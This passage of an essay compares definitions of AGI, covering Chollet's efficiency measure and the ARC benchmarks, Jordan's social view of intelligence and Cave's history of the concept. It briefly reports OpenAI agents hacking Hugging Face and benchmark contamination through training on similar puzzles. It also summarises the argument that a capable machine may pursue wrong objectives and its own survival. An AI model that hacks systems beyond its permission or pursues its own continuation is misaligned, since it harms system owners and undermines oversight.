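Chollet averages this over the courses of practice the system might go through, and then over all the tasks in the chosen range. He measures the three quantities against the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program already present in the system before practice. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives, added up step by step. If a slow learner fails to absorb something the first time, Chollet counts it again when the learner receives it again.

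Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that is still missing, given both the untrained system and the simplest program that would handle the practice perfectly. If the test only repeats the practice, the difficulty is zero, so the task contributes nothing, however well the system performs.

Suppose the card game has a difficulty of 0.5 and both systems have priors of 0.1. If the fast learner's experience is 0.4, its ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. If the slow learner's experience is 0.9, its ratio is 0.5 ÷ 1.0, or 0.5. The two have equal skill, but the fast learner counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

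Nobody can calculate these quantities or Legg and Hutter's K exactly, and Chollet offered the formula as a way of thinking from which researchers might derive usable approximations. Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for all agents, whereas Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a chosen range of tasks, and he chooses the tasks that matter to people.

Chollet compared general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a general factor of fitness would emerge from a set of athletic tests, but the fittest person alive could not survive on the surface of Venus. The mind has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet therefore considered AGI "in an absolute sense" an unsound goal and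 preferred to aim for a generality comparable to that of humans.

### Puzzles that nobody has practised

To put the idea into practice, Chollet wrote the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, followed by a final input without its output. The test-taker has to work out the rule from the examples alone and draw the missing output cell by cell. In one puzzle, the input contains a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and the rule is to extend the line until it meets the obstacle and then bounce it off.

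Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not write solutions in advance. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only what some developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as the expectation that objects hold together and a sense of small numbers. Because test-takers need little prior knowledge and see only a few examples, he hoped that differences in score would reflect how efficiently they learn.

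Chollet acknowledged that he had not shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else, and he warned that programs might find unintelligent shortcuts. He expected that a machine that matched people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but he called this claim highly speculative and compared it to Newell's hopes for chess.

In the first public ARC contest, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey of the ARC tests, finds that most approaches stayed below 20% until 2024, even though language models grew enormously in that time. The best contest entry in 2024 reached 53.5%, partly by adjusting the model's weights on each puzzle's own examples, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 models made further gains by reasoning at length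 before they answered.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet had co-founded to run the contests, responded in March 2025 with a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. A person needs about five minutes to solve one of them, compared with about 30 seconds for one of the originals. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the new set when Chollet and colleagues described it in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025.

In March 2026 the foundation introduced a third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get a few keys and can click on a cell, but they aren't told the rules or even the aim and must work out both by trying things. For each level that a model finishes, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. Counting actions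 brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, because each action is a piece of experience.

The best model at the launch scored 0.5%. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as the median person, so any level it finished was worth at least 4%. The best model must therefore have finished very few levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models typically noticed a local effect, such as a key that rotated an object, and then drew the wrong conclusion about how the whole game worked.

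Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the test.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

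Most of the figures from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes GPT-6.2 Astra's standard-setup score of 70.3%.

### One model, two scores

Under the standard setup, a model loses its private reasoning after every move and carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and compresses the older parts of a long session. OpenAI had complained about the difference in the summer, writing in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers fit the surrounding software to each model. The foundation replied that a common setup was the only fair way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

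People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup is the better match for a comparison with humans. The standard setup shows what a model can do without help its maker tailored to it. The choice of setup can change how models rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, and 97.7% on the adapted one, behind it. For GPT-6 Astra, the setup made more difference than the amount of reasoning. It scored at least 96.7% on the adapted setup at every reasoning level, but between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard one. The foundation now publishes both scores.

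ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, on the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is demanding because it is the median among only those players who completed the level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person would not score 100%.

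When the foundation gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. Chollet's 2019 paper separates the intelligent process from the "skill program" it produces, and suggests that a machine able to solve ARC might work by writing programs, much as Astra did. Gary Marcus, who had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he denied that the score proved AGI and said that the key question was how robust the ability is.

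### A test that keeps expiring

The first ARC lasted about five years and the second just over one. The third lasted six months, half the time Chollet had predicted, according to a remark of his quoted on Hacker News.

On the favourable reading, the tests were good measuring instruments. Scores on the first ARC barely moved while companies made language models bigger, then jumped when they taught models to reason before answering, a change that also made coding agents useful. The foundation calls the first ARC the only benchmark of its time to identify that change precisely. The foundation is judging its own test, but the timing of the jump fits its claim.

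On the other reading, the high scores came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions. It saw evidence of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained the code.

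Such practice exposes a gap between the definition and the test. Chollet's formula divides by everything relevant that a system knew or experienced. The ARC score counts only what happens during the test, so a company can raise it with practice beforehand. Skill gained this way may not transfer to other tests. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though both tests are supposed to measure the same kind of adaptability.

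It is harder to get a high score on the third version by preparing for the test. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them deliberately unlike the public ones. It also hired researchers to build software around a model for three public games, then tested that software on games the researchers had not seen. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the program. Astra's results on the private games are therefore good evidence that it can learn something new quickly, though we can't tell from them how many similar games it had played in training.

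The ARC tests have guided research better as a series of next steps than as a final goal. The foundation behind them defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it designs each version to find what is still missing. It did not declare AGI when Astra succeeded, because its games have fixed rules and clear endings, and the real world often has neither. Critics reply that ARC has become one more score to chase. Now that machines can solve ARC, a better check than another set of puzzles would be to test whether the best solvers also learn ordinary human tasks from a few demonstrations, as Chollet predicted in 2019.

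### Adaptable specialists

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv also want speed of learning as the goal, but they would drop the word "general" and stop using humans as the standard. They argue that evolution made humans good at what helped them survive. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but chess turned out to be much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write, so they consider him good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

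They require any goal for the field to be feasible, consistent with its own wording, and possible to assess. They find that every well-known definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests. Legg and Hutter's fails on feasibility, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. The definitions of Hassabis and of Hendrycks and colleagues fail on consistency, because they call a system general for matching humans, who are not general. They list OpenAI's "economically valuable work" twice, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess.

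Some of these objections are stronger than others. Legg and Hutter offered a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". A general practitioner cannot perform every operation, but few people would call the title a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that wording matters when it names a field's end goal, because people who believe that humans are general may settle for imitating them. That is a fair warning about using humans as the standard, but it doesn't show that the definitions are incoherent.

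Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. The system need not be good at everything at first, and they expect several specialised models to work together.

Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that SAI is close to Chollet's definition, but they leave out his allowance for priors and experience. This makes their measure easier to cheat, because a developer could make a system adapt quickly by training it beforehand on similar tasks. SAI also has trouble meeting their own third requirement. They leave others to decide what makes a task useful, so an evaluator would face a list of tasks as open-ended as the one they object to in OpenAI's definition.

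They also recommend that systems learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world behaves, and that the field rely less on language models that predict one word at a time. LeCun has argued that errors in such models compound. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is about 37%, and for 700 steps it is below 0.1%. This calculation applies only if a model cannot recover from a mistake. In the ARC games a model sees the result of each move and can correct itself, and Astra was still keeping precise notes on its position at frame 708 of one game.

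### Is the brain general?

The view that humans are specialists led to a public quarrel in December 2025, when Demis Hassabis wrote on social media that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Hassabis claimed that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, appealing to the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, whose unlimited memory lets it carry out any computation.

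Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is general even in this sense. But they mainly argue that it would not matter if it were, because real brains can handle only a minute fraction of possible problems, and people fail to notice the rest.

Both sides measure the brain against the wrong set of problems. Generality in Turing's sense is too easy to achieve, since given enough memory, a 1980s home computer has it too, and nobody would call that computer intelligent. The fraction of all possible problems that a brain can handle is also a poor measure, because most possible problems have no pattern and no use. Unlike the old computer, a person can learn a new job in weeks with little instruction. Chollet wanted to measure this speed of learning, and Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure it too.

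### No free lunch

The mathematical support for specialisation is the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, if someone is looking for a black card in a row of face-down cards, and every arrangement of black and white is equally likely, the cards already turned over give no information about the others. No rule for choosing the next card can therefore beat any other on average.

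Now suppose black cards tend to lie next to one another. A player who finds one and tries its neighbours will do better than a player who picks at random. The theorem still holds, but it no longer describes the game, because the arrangements are not equally likely.

The theorem does not support the conclusions Goldfeder and colleagues draw from it, that any goal covering everything computable is infeasible and that specialists will beat generalists. It requires an even average over all problems, while Legg and Hutter's score gives more weight to simple environments. Even in that even average, a specialist does no better than a generalist. Chollet cites the same theorem in his 2019 paper, but he notes that problems in our universe are not spread evenly over all the possibilities, and he concludes only that a learner has to make some assumptions. Protein folding and laundry folding both take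 place in a world where objects persist and the same causes have the same effects, so a single set of assumptions could serve for both.

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is that a system that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but a child who learns to read can use that skill in every school subject. They accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks have a common structure and can hurt when they compete, so whether the argument holds depends on evidence about particular tasks.

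That evidence is mixed. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made its gains by concentrating on one problem. ARC-AGI-2 offers a closer comparison because specialists and general models have attempted the same kind of puzzle. In 2025 the best contest entry, a small model prepared for the test, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best commercial model that December scored 37.6%, at a cost ARC Prize put at $2.20 per puzzle. The general model solved more of the puzzles, but the specialist solved more per dollar.

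A year later the contest entries had nearly caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, against 95.8% for GPT-6.2. Specialisation saved a great deal of money on a known test, but general models were the first to score well on the interactive games.

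## The case for treating intelligence as social

Chollet, Goldfeder and the defenders of AGI disagree about how to measure intelligence, but they all measure one system at a time. Jordan thinks a single system is the wrong unit, since people owe so much of their intelligence to one another. He adds that a field that starts from the single mind tends to build the machine first and treat its social consequences as an "afterthought".

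Jordan helped build the technology he criticises. In 1991 he, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a method in which several small learning systems split a task and another system decides how much to rely on each. Schrepel writes in *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, the introduction to a podcast interview of November 2026, that "intelligence" was not the subject Jordan had meant to work on, and that he learned mostly from economics how people in a group can do better than any of them would alone. Accepting an award in June 2025, Jordan (2025) said that a "Frankenstein mindset" had come to dominate Silicon Valley, with the goal of imitating and somehow surpassing human intelligence.

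### Civil engineers never built a bricklayer

The argument predates the chatbots. In April 2018 the economist Brad DeLong posted extracts from an essay by Jordan in Equitable Growth's *We call them "AI", but that confuses and distracts us*, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published the essay in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. Jordan distinguishes "human-imitative AI", which tries to reproduce human abilities in a machine, from two other projects. Intelligence augmentation uses computers to extend what people can do, as a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure consists of large systems of people, machines and data that run things like transport networks.

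Jordan argues that imitating people is neither sufficient nor necessary for building infrastructure. Self-driving cars, he says, raise engineering problems that may have little to do with human skills, and civil engineering did not begin with a plan for an artificial carpenter or bricklayer. People also did not evolve to make decisions on the scale that infrastructure requires, so a faithful imitation of human reasoning would copy its weaknesses.

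Half of this argument is weaker than it was in 2018, when Jordan could say that human-imitative AI had had limited success. Single models have since learned to write software and prove theorems, which makes it much more plausible that one capable system could solve many of the other problems. His point that imitation is unnecessary has held up better. Around 2000, Amazon was already using machine learning to detect fraud and make predictions about its supply chain without needing a human-like mind.

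Jordan wanted a new branch of engineering, with principles designers could use to predict which systems will hold up. He thought society was building its large decision-making systems the way people built bridges before civil engineering, when some of the bridges fell down. In his 2025 paper, Jordan adds that "we are winging it" and that AI has no foundation like Schrödinger's and Maxwell's equations, which chemical and electrical engineers used to develop simpler, modular designs.

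In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article*, a reply to the essay, the Harvard computer scientist Grosz (2019) supported the call for an engineering discipline and for systems that work as their makers claim. She also took from the essay that many people have lost sight of the richness of human intelligence. Someone could accept that point and still keep intelligence as the goal, as long as the goal included its social side. Jordan's 2025 paper is compatible with this view, because he describes real-world intelligence as a social, economic and cultural concept as much as a cognitive one. His disagreement with those who defend the goal is therefore partly about what "intelligence" means.

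### One model, many writers

A language model is fluent because a huge number of people wrote its training text. Where those people agree, training turns their agreement into useful abstractions, which strengthen the illusion that there is a person on the other side. Jordan concedes that comparing the model to a person seems irresistible, but he said in a 2025 podcast interview, Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI*, that users are "interacting with a collective, not a singular intelligence". He therefore compares the model to a culture, which also stores stories, opinions and abstractions.

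The choice of comparison affects what a user thinks to check. When a doctor says that a drug is safe in pregnancy, we judge the answer partly by judging the doctor. An answer drawn from thousands of articles, leaflets and forum posts needs other checks, such as how old the sources are and whether they describe patients like this one. Computer scientists call a record of where data came from "provenance". According to Schrepel, Jordan complains that nobody keeps one for language models, and that the models have no "error bars" and sound equally certain whatever the user tells them.

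Considering the people who wrote the training data also means considering their interests. Under an implicit bargain, search engines used their pages for free and sent them visitors in return. A chatbot answers the question itself, so fewer people visit the pages. Jordan told Schrepel that AI summaries have weakened the incentive to write for Wikipedia. If he is right, developers are damaging a source of their own training data, and they would not notice the damage by testing the model.

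"Culture" is a selective metaphor too. It draws attention to the many people whose writing a model learns from, but it can obscure the control a company has over the model. The company chooses the training data, adjusts the model's answers and can withdraw it from sale, whereas nobody owns a culture or can change it overnight.

### Thirty mice in a maze

Jordan's other main claim is that intelligence includes acting well when information is missing. A bank can calculate its clients' average balance from its own records, but a hospital that wants to know whether a treatment will help future patients has to infer this from a sample of past ones.

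More data will often shrink that kind of uncertainty. But data may also be old or come from a setting unlike the one where it will be used, and Jordan says our uncertainty should then grow. The hardest case is when the other party to a deal knows something and has a reason to hide it. Economists call this information asymmetry, and collecting a bigger sample tends not to remove it.

To show what groups add, Jordan uses a laboratory maze where a mouse learns that there is twice as much food on the left as on the right. Its best policy is to go left every time, but real mice, like people in similar situations, often go left only twice as often as right. Psychologists call this probability matching. It is a mistake for a mouse on its own. If the food is on the left in two-thirds of trials and on the right in the rest, a mouse that always goes left finds it 67% of the time, while one that matches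 finds it 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 56% of the time.

Now suppose that 30 mice enter together, that each needs one unit of food, and that there are 20 units on the left and 10 on the right. If every mouse picks the better side, all 30 crowd into the left branch and the 10 units on the right go to waste. If each mouse independently goes left with probability two-thirds, the average numbers are

30 × 2/3 = 20 on the left, and 30 × 1/3 = 10 on the right

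which match the food. Chance usually makes the split a little uneven, so about 2 units go uneaten on average, instead of 10. A single mouse has little to gain by behaving differently, since there is about as much food per mouse on one side as on the other. Jordan finds it an appealing explanation that evolution settled on the habit for this reason. The arithmetic shows that the habit would pay in a group, though it can't show that this is why mice have it.

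A planner who knew where the food was could beat the matching rule by sending exactly 20 mice left and 10 right, which would waste nothing. Jordan's case therefore depends on whether a planner could learn this. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the knowledge that an economy uses, because it is scattered among the people who have it. Jordan made a similar point about AI when he told Schrepel that a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything" makes little sense, because people keep much of what they know local, for privacy or competitive advantage.

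Groups can also reduce uncertainty for everyone in them. Someone who forages alone may find no fruit on a given day, but with a produce market they can count on buying it and, in Jordan's example, might open a pastry shop.

### Designing for people with interests of their own

Jordan wants designers to build these considerations into their algorithms from the start. Machine learning already combines computing with statistics, econometrics combines statistics with economics, and algorithmic game theory combines economics with computing. He wants to combine computing, statistics and economics, and his example of a marketplace that tests products before selling them shows why.

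Suppose a test passes 5% of bad products and 80% of good ones, and a supplier pays $10,000 to enter. If approval is worth $1 million, the supplier of a bad product can expect a profit of 0.05 × $1,000,000 − $10,000, or $40,000. Suppliers will enter many bad products, and many will pass, although the test is as accurate as before. If the marketplace caps the reward at $200,000, the expected profit falls to zero for a bad product but is still $150,000 for a good one.

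The general rule uses an "e-value", a number that the marketplace calculates from the test data and that averages at most 1 when the product is bad. Here the e-value is 20 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A bad product passes 5% of the time, so its e-value averages 0.05 × 20 = 1. The supplier gets back its fee multiplied by the e-value. Jordan reports that he and his colleagues proved that such contracts keep suppliers honest if and only if every option on offer takes this form.

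His three-layer data market applies the same thinking to privacy. A user gives a platform data in return for a service, and the platform sells the data to a buyer. Before selling, the platform can add noise, meaning random errors that make it harder for the buyer to learn about any one person. The noise gives the user more privacy, but the buyer gets less accurate data and pays less.

| | Data sold as they are | Data sold with noise |
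|---|---|---|
| Value of the service to the user | 5 | 5 |
| User's loss of privacy | 7 | 3 |
| User's net gain | −2 | 2 |
| Price the buyer pays | 9 | 6 |
| Cost of running the service | 2 | 2 |
| Platform's profit if the user stays | 7 | 4 |

The platform would rather earn 7 than 4, but at 7 the user loses more privacy than the service is worth and leaves, so the platform has nothing to sell. The platform therefore also gains from adding noise. With too much noise, the buyer would pay less than 2 and the platform would have to close the service. The best amount of noise depends on what the user, the platform and the buyer all want, which is why Jordan objects when people reduce privacy to black-and-white rules.

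This result depends mostly on the user being free to leave. If there is no other platform and the user would lose 3 by giving this one up, the user does better to stay at a loss of 2, and the platform can sell the data without noise. A user who never hears about the sale won't leave either.

Jordan's paper also describes prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses local data to correct a general model's predictions without assuming the model is accurate. Suppose a model predicts that 32% of a hospital's patients will respond to a treatment. The hospital follows up 200 of them and finds that the model predicted 30% for this group but only 24% responded. It subtracts the 6-point error from 32% to estimate that 26% of all its patients will respond, and uses the spread of the errors in the 200 cases to work out how far off that estimate might be.

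Jordan's real-world example is recorded music, where a three-way market links musicians, listeners and brands. He discloses that he sits on the board of UnitedMasters, the music company in the example. Companies including EDF, Orange and the asset-management arm of BNP Paribas sponsor his research chair, "Markets and Learning". These ties don't affect the proofs, which anyone can check, but a board member's account is weak evidence that such a market serves musicians well. The paper's other examples are sketches of how a system might work.

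### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

Jordan has allies who start from the social sciences. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans called the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived".

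Shalizi (2025) explains the "cultural" part in a blog post. Knowledge passes from one mind to another through something outside both, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. Cultural technologies such as writing, printing and sound recording change how this happens. Shalizi includes language models among them and calls them more a new form of information retrieval than a kind of mind.

Large models are called "social" because, like markets and bureaucracies, they condense what many people know into something strangers can use, and lose detail in the process. The price of wheat reduces what thousands of farmers and traders know about the harvest to one number, which a baker can act on without meeting any of them. A census form reduces a household to a few boxes so that officials far away can plan schools.

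People who see intelligence as social can still think AI is important. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) think AI may turn out to be very important, as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution", but they consider it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Information retrieval now seems too narrow a description of AI models. In October 2026, a single OpenAI model produced hundreds of new mathematical results, which it could not have looked up because no one had written the proofs. Markets are a better comparison because they also produce something new, a price that no trader knew beforehand.

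Models also act in ways that libraries don't. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, Jordan blamed the incident on bad engineering practice and said that OpenAI had let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged it. If he is right, the motive came from the people who set up the experiment, which fits Farrell and Shalizi's view. But the owner of a hacked computer needs protection from the agent regardless of who supplied the motive, and comparing models to libraries and price systems doesn't help anyone design that protection.

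Farrell defended the argument five months after the *Science* article, in a post reproduced in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025). He granted that the models had improved on various measures, and noted that even Sam Altman had begun to play down talk of AGI. But what company heads say about AGI is not good evidence for either side, and about a year later OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era".

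Farrell's co-author Evans had earlier joined Jordan in writing a broader attack on the goal, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). Its seven authors also include the political theorist Danielle Allen and the AI scholar Kate Crawford. *How AI Fails Us* criticises a vision of large autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields, and argues that this vision treats intelligence as "autonomous rather than social and relational". Because their authorship overlaps, this paper, Farrell's and Jordan's are not three independent verdicts.

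Siddarth and colleagues opposed the vision of centralised general intelligence for two reasons. They argued that it is unproductive, because developers aim at artificial measures of how well a machine replicates a person when they could be extending what people can do. They also argued that it is dangerous, because it tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite. They wanted researchers and funders to support many approaches instead, and cited Taiwan's digital democracy project and Wikipedia as examples of success.

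The charge that the goal is unproductive was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now that general models do useful work in many fields. Wikipedia supports both sides, because volunteers built it by cooperating and developers then trained general models on it. The worry about power becomes more serious as the models improve.

### What a market can and cannot do

Jordan objects to the way the term "AI" stretches the word "intelligence", but he also stretches it by applying it to cultures and markets. A chess player, a culture and a market for fruit have little in common, since the player wants to win and a market doesn't want anything. When he writes that cultures "have personalities", he describes them in terms meant for individual people, just as the companies do with their systems.

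Jordan's best answer is that his designs can aim at what economists call social welfare, so he doesn't need the word "intelligence." He defines social welfare as the difference between what each person was willing to pay for something and what they actually paid, added up over everyone involved. If a listener would have paid $12 for a concert ticket and gets it for $8, the sale adds $4. This is a much clearer target than intelligence, but it has its own bias. A rich person will pay more than a poor one for the same thing, so a small convenience for the rich can count for more than a medicine for the poor.

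Markets also fail in well-known ways. A seller with no competitors can charge too much, and a factory's customers don't pay for the smoke that its neighbours breathe. Data markets can have both problems. Someone who sells the results of a genetic test also reveals something about their siblings and children, who never agreed to the sale and get none of the money. Individual bargains between users and platforms would not fix this.

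Jordan can reply that economists have studied market failures for decades, and that he wants to bring their methods into computing because uncorrected markets go wrong. The product-testing contract is designed for suppliers who know more about their products than the marketplace does. He expects new roles such as auditors, brokers and insurers to appear in the networks around AI, and says regulators could use them to exert control. But each design works only if its assumptions hold. The marketplace has to know how often its test passes bad products, and somebody has to make a platform without competitors add noise to its data when selling the raw data would earn it more.

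### Pooled data keep working

The hardest evidence for Jordan to explain is the progress of single models that learned from pooled data. He says intelligence includes "knowing how to act when one's knowledge is partial". The ARC-AGI-3 games test that ability, and GPT-6 Astra nearly solved them. So large models can learn to act under some kinds of uncertainty without markets or contracts.

Jordan can answer that these are the easiest kinds. Nobody in an ARC game profits from hiding information. In mathematics, most of the information a model needs is public, and a computer can often check the answer. But getting better at mathematics doesn't give a model access to a hospital's records, a company's costs or a negotiator's lowest acceptable price. These are not in anyone's training data, and their owners have good reasons to keep them out.

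This reply is strong against the idea of one model that knows everything, but weaker against general models. A company can run a general model on its own private data without sending anything back to the developer. Jordan told Cerf he was almost certain companies would do this with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and bypass OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, knowledge will stay local, as he says, but the companies will still rely on the general-purpose models that the goal he criticises helped to produce.

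Cerf asked Jordan about Hinton, who warns that AI could threaten human existence. As Jordan summarised Hinton's view, people could copy a brain-like machine as often as they liked and combine what all the copies learn, which would quickly lead to superintelligence. In a brief reply, Jordan called this science fiction and said that none of the steps was credible. The idea of combining what copies learn deserves a fuller answer, because it resembles Jordan's own view that groups know more than individuals. No secrets need to be kept between copies of one model, so they could share what they learn without the contracts and incentives that people need. Jordan could still reply that copies working for rival companies would serve competing interests and have to keep secrets.

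## The case against a single goal called intelligence

Chollet wants a sharper definition of intelligence and Jordan wants a wider one, but other critics doubt that any definition would make the word a safe guide for a whole field. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) examines what people have used the idea of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is.

Stephen Cave of the University of Cambridge calls intelligence a "thick concept", the philosophers' term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a firefighter brave, for example, describes how she behaves in danger and also praises her for it. Similarly, a teacher who calls a child intelligent says something about how the child reasons and usually thinks better of the child for it. A research goal called intelligence therefore sounds worthwhile before anyone has argued that it is.

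### A long history of ranking people

Aristotle thought that some people were "marked out for subjection, others for rule" from birth, and that reason distinguished the rulers. This put masters above slaves, men above women and people above animals. Plato's earlier proposal that philosophers should rule would have overturned the politics of the time, whereas Aristotle was defending existing arrangements.

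For most of the next two thousand years, European rulers rarely needed this argument, because they claimed power from God or by inheritance. Cave dates its return to the seventeenth century. Republicans needed something to replace hereditary rank, and Thomas Jefferson later wrote of a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talent. Colonial powers justified seizing other people's land by claiming that the inhabitants were mentally unfit to govern themselves.

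Nineteenth-century researchers measured skulls in the hope of confirming a racial order they already believed in, but the evidence did not support it. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton argued that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success in life. He later coined the word "eugenics" for the project of getting supposedly superior people to have more children and the poor to have fewer. According to Cave, "intelligence" was an uncommon word in English until the eugenics movement helped to spread it.

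The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first test that resembled a modern IQ test in 1905, to find schoolchildren who needed special teaching. A ten-year-old who did only as well as a typical seven-year-old had a "mental age" of seven. In 1916 Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford and a eugenicist, published an expanded version that gave everyone a single number, their mental age divided by their actual age and multiplied by 100. That ten-year-old had an IQ of 70. Terman predicted that further research would find "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

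During the First World War, Terman's circle persuaded the US Army to test its recruits, eventually 1.75 million of them. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in a 1923 book that ranked northern Europeans highest, Black Americans lowest and other Europeans in between. Cave says Brigham's work contributed to racial segregation and to stricter immigration laws, which kept many Jews out of the United States as the Nazis gained strength. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences had no basis.

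### Five suspicions about the AI debate

Cave suggests five ways this history may still affect how people think about AI. He offers them as lines of enquiry, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

He thinks people in AI overrate intelligence. In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence", and about 8,000 people signed an open letter that repeated the claim. Many people in the eighteenth century would have credited hard work and thrift. The psychologist Ian Deary, who studies intelligence, writes that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom or leadership. The claim is true if "intelligence" covers every human talent, but then a machine that scores well on tests of reasoning has only part of what built civilisation.

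Cave also suspects that admiration for intelligence keeps people out of the field. He cites a 2015 study of American academics, which found fewer women and African Americans in disciplines whose members think success takes brilliance. This is the best evidence he gives for any of the five. The study covers only academic disciplines, though, so he has to assume that something similar happens in companies. Women held about one in five technology jobs at Google and Microsoft in 2019, but those figures don't show why.

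Cave also suspects that selling a technology as intelligent may encourage people to expect an engineering solution to climate change and put off consuming less, because Europeans long associated intelligence with mastering nature. This is plausible, but Cave has no measurements of whether anyone reasons this way.

His point about jobs was stronger in 2020. He thought commentators worried about lawyers and journalists because they saw professionals as the intelligent class, while research showed that automated systems were more likely to harm people who were already marginalised. Now that general models write software and prove theorems, there is more reason to worry about professionals, although poorer people may still be hurt more.

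Finally, Cave connects the old belief that the clever are entitled to rule with the fear that a superintelligent machine would enslave us. He quotes the AI scholar Kate Crawford, who observed that the loudest voices on this danger belonged to affluent white men, the people whose position that belief had justified. This might explain who is most afraid, but not whether they are right. The usual argument for the danger, summarised in a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), does not depend on who deserves power. It is that people find it hard to specify objectives correctly, so a capable machine may pursue the wrong ones, and that resources and its own survival will be useful to it whatever its objective is.

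### What the testers reply

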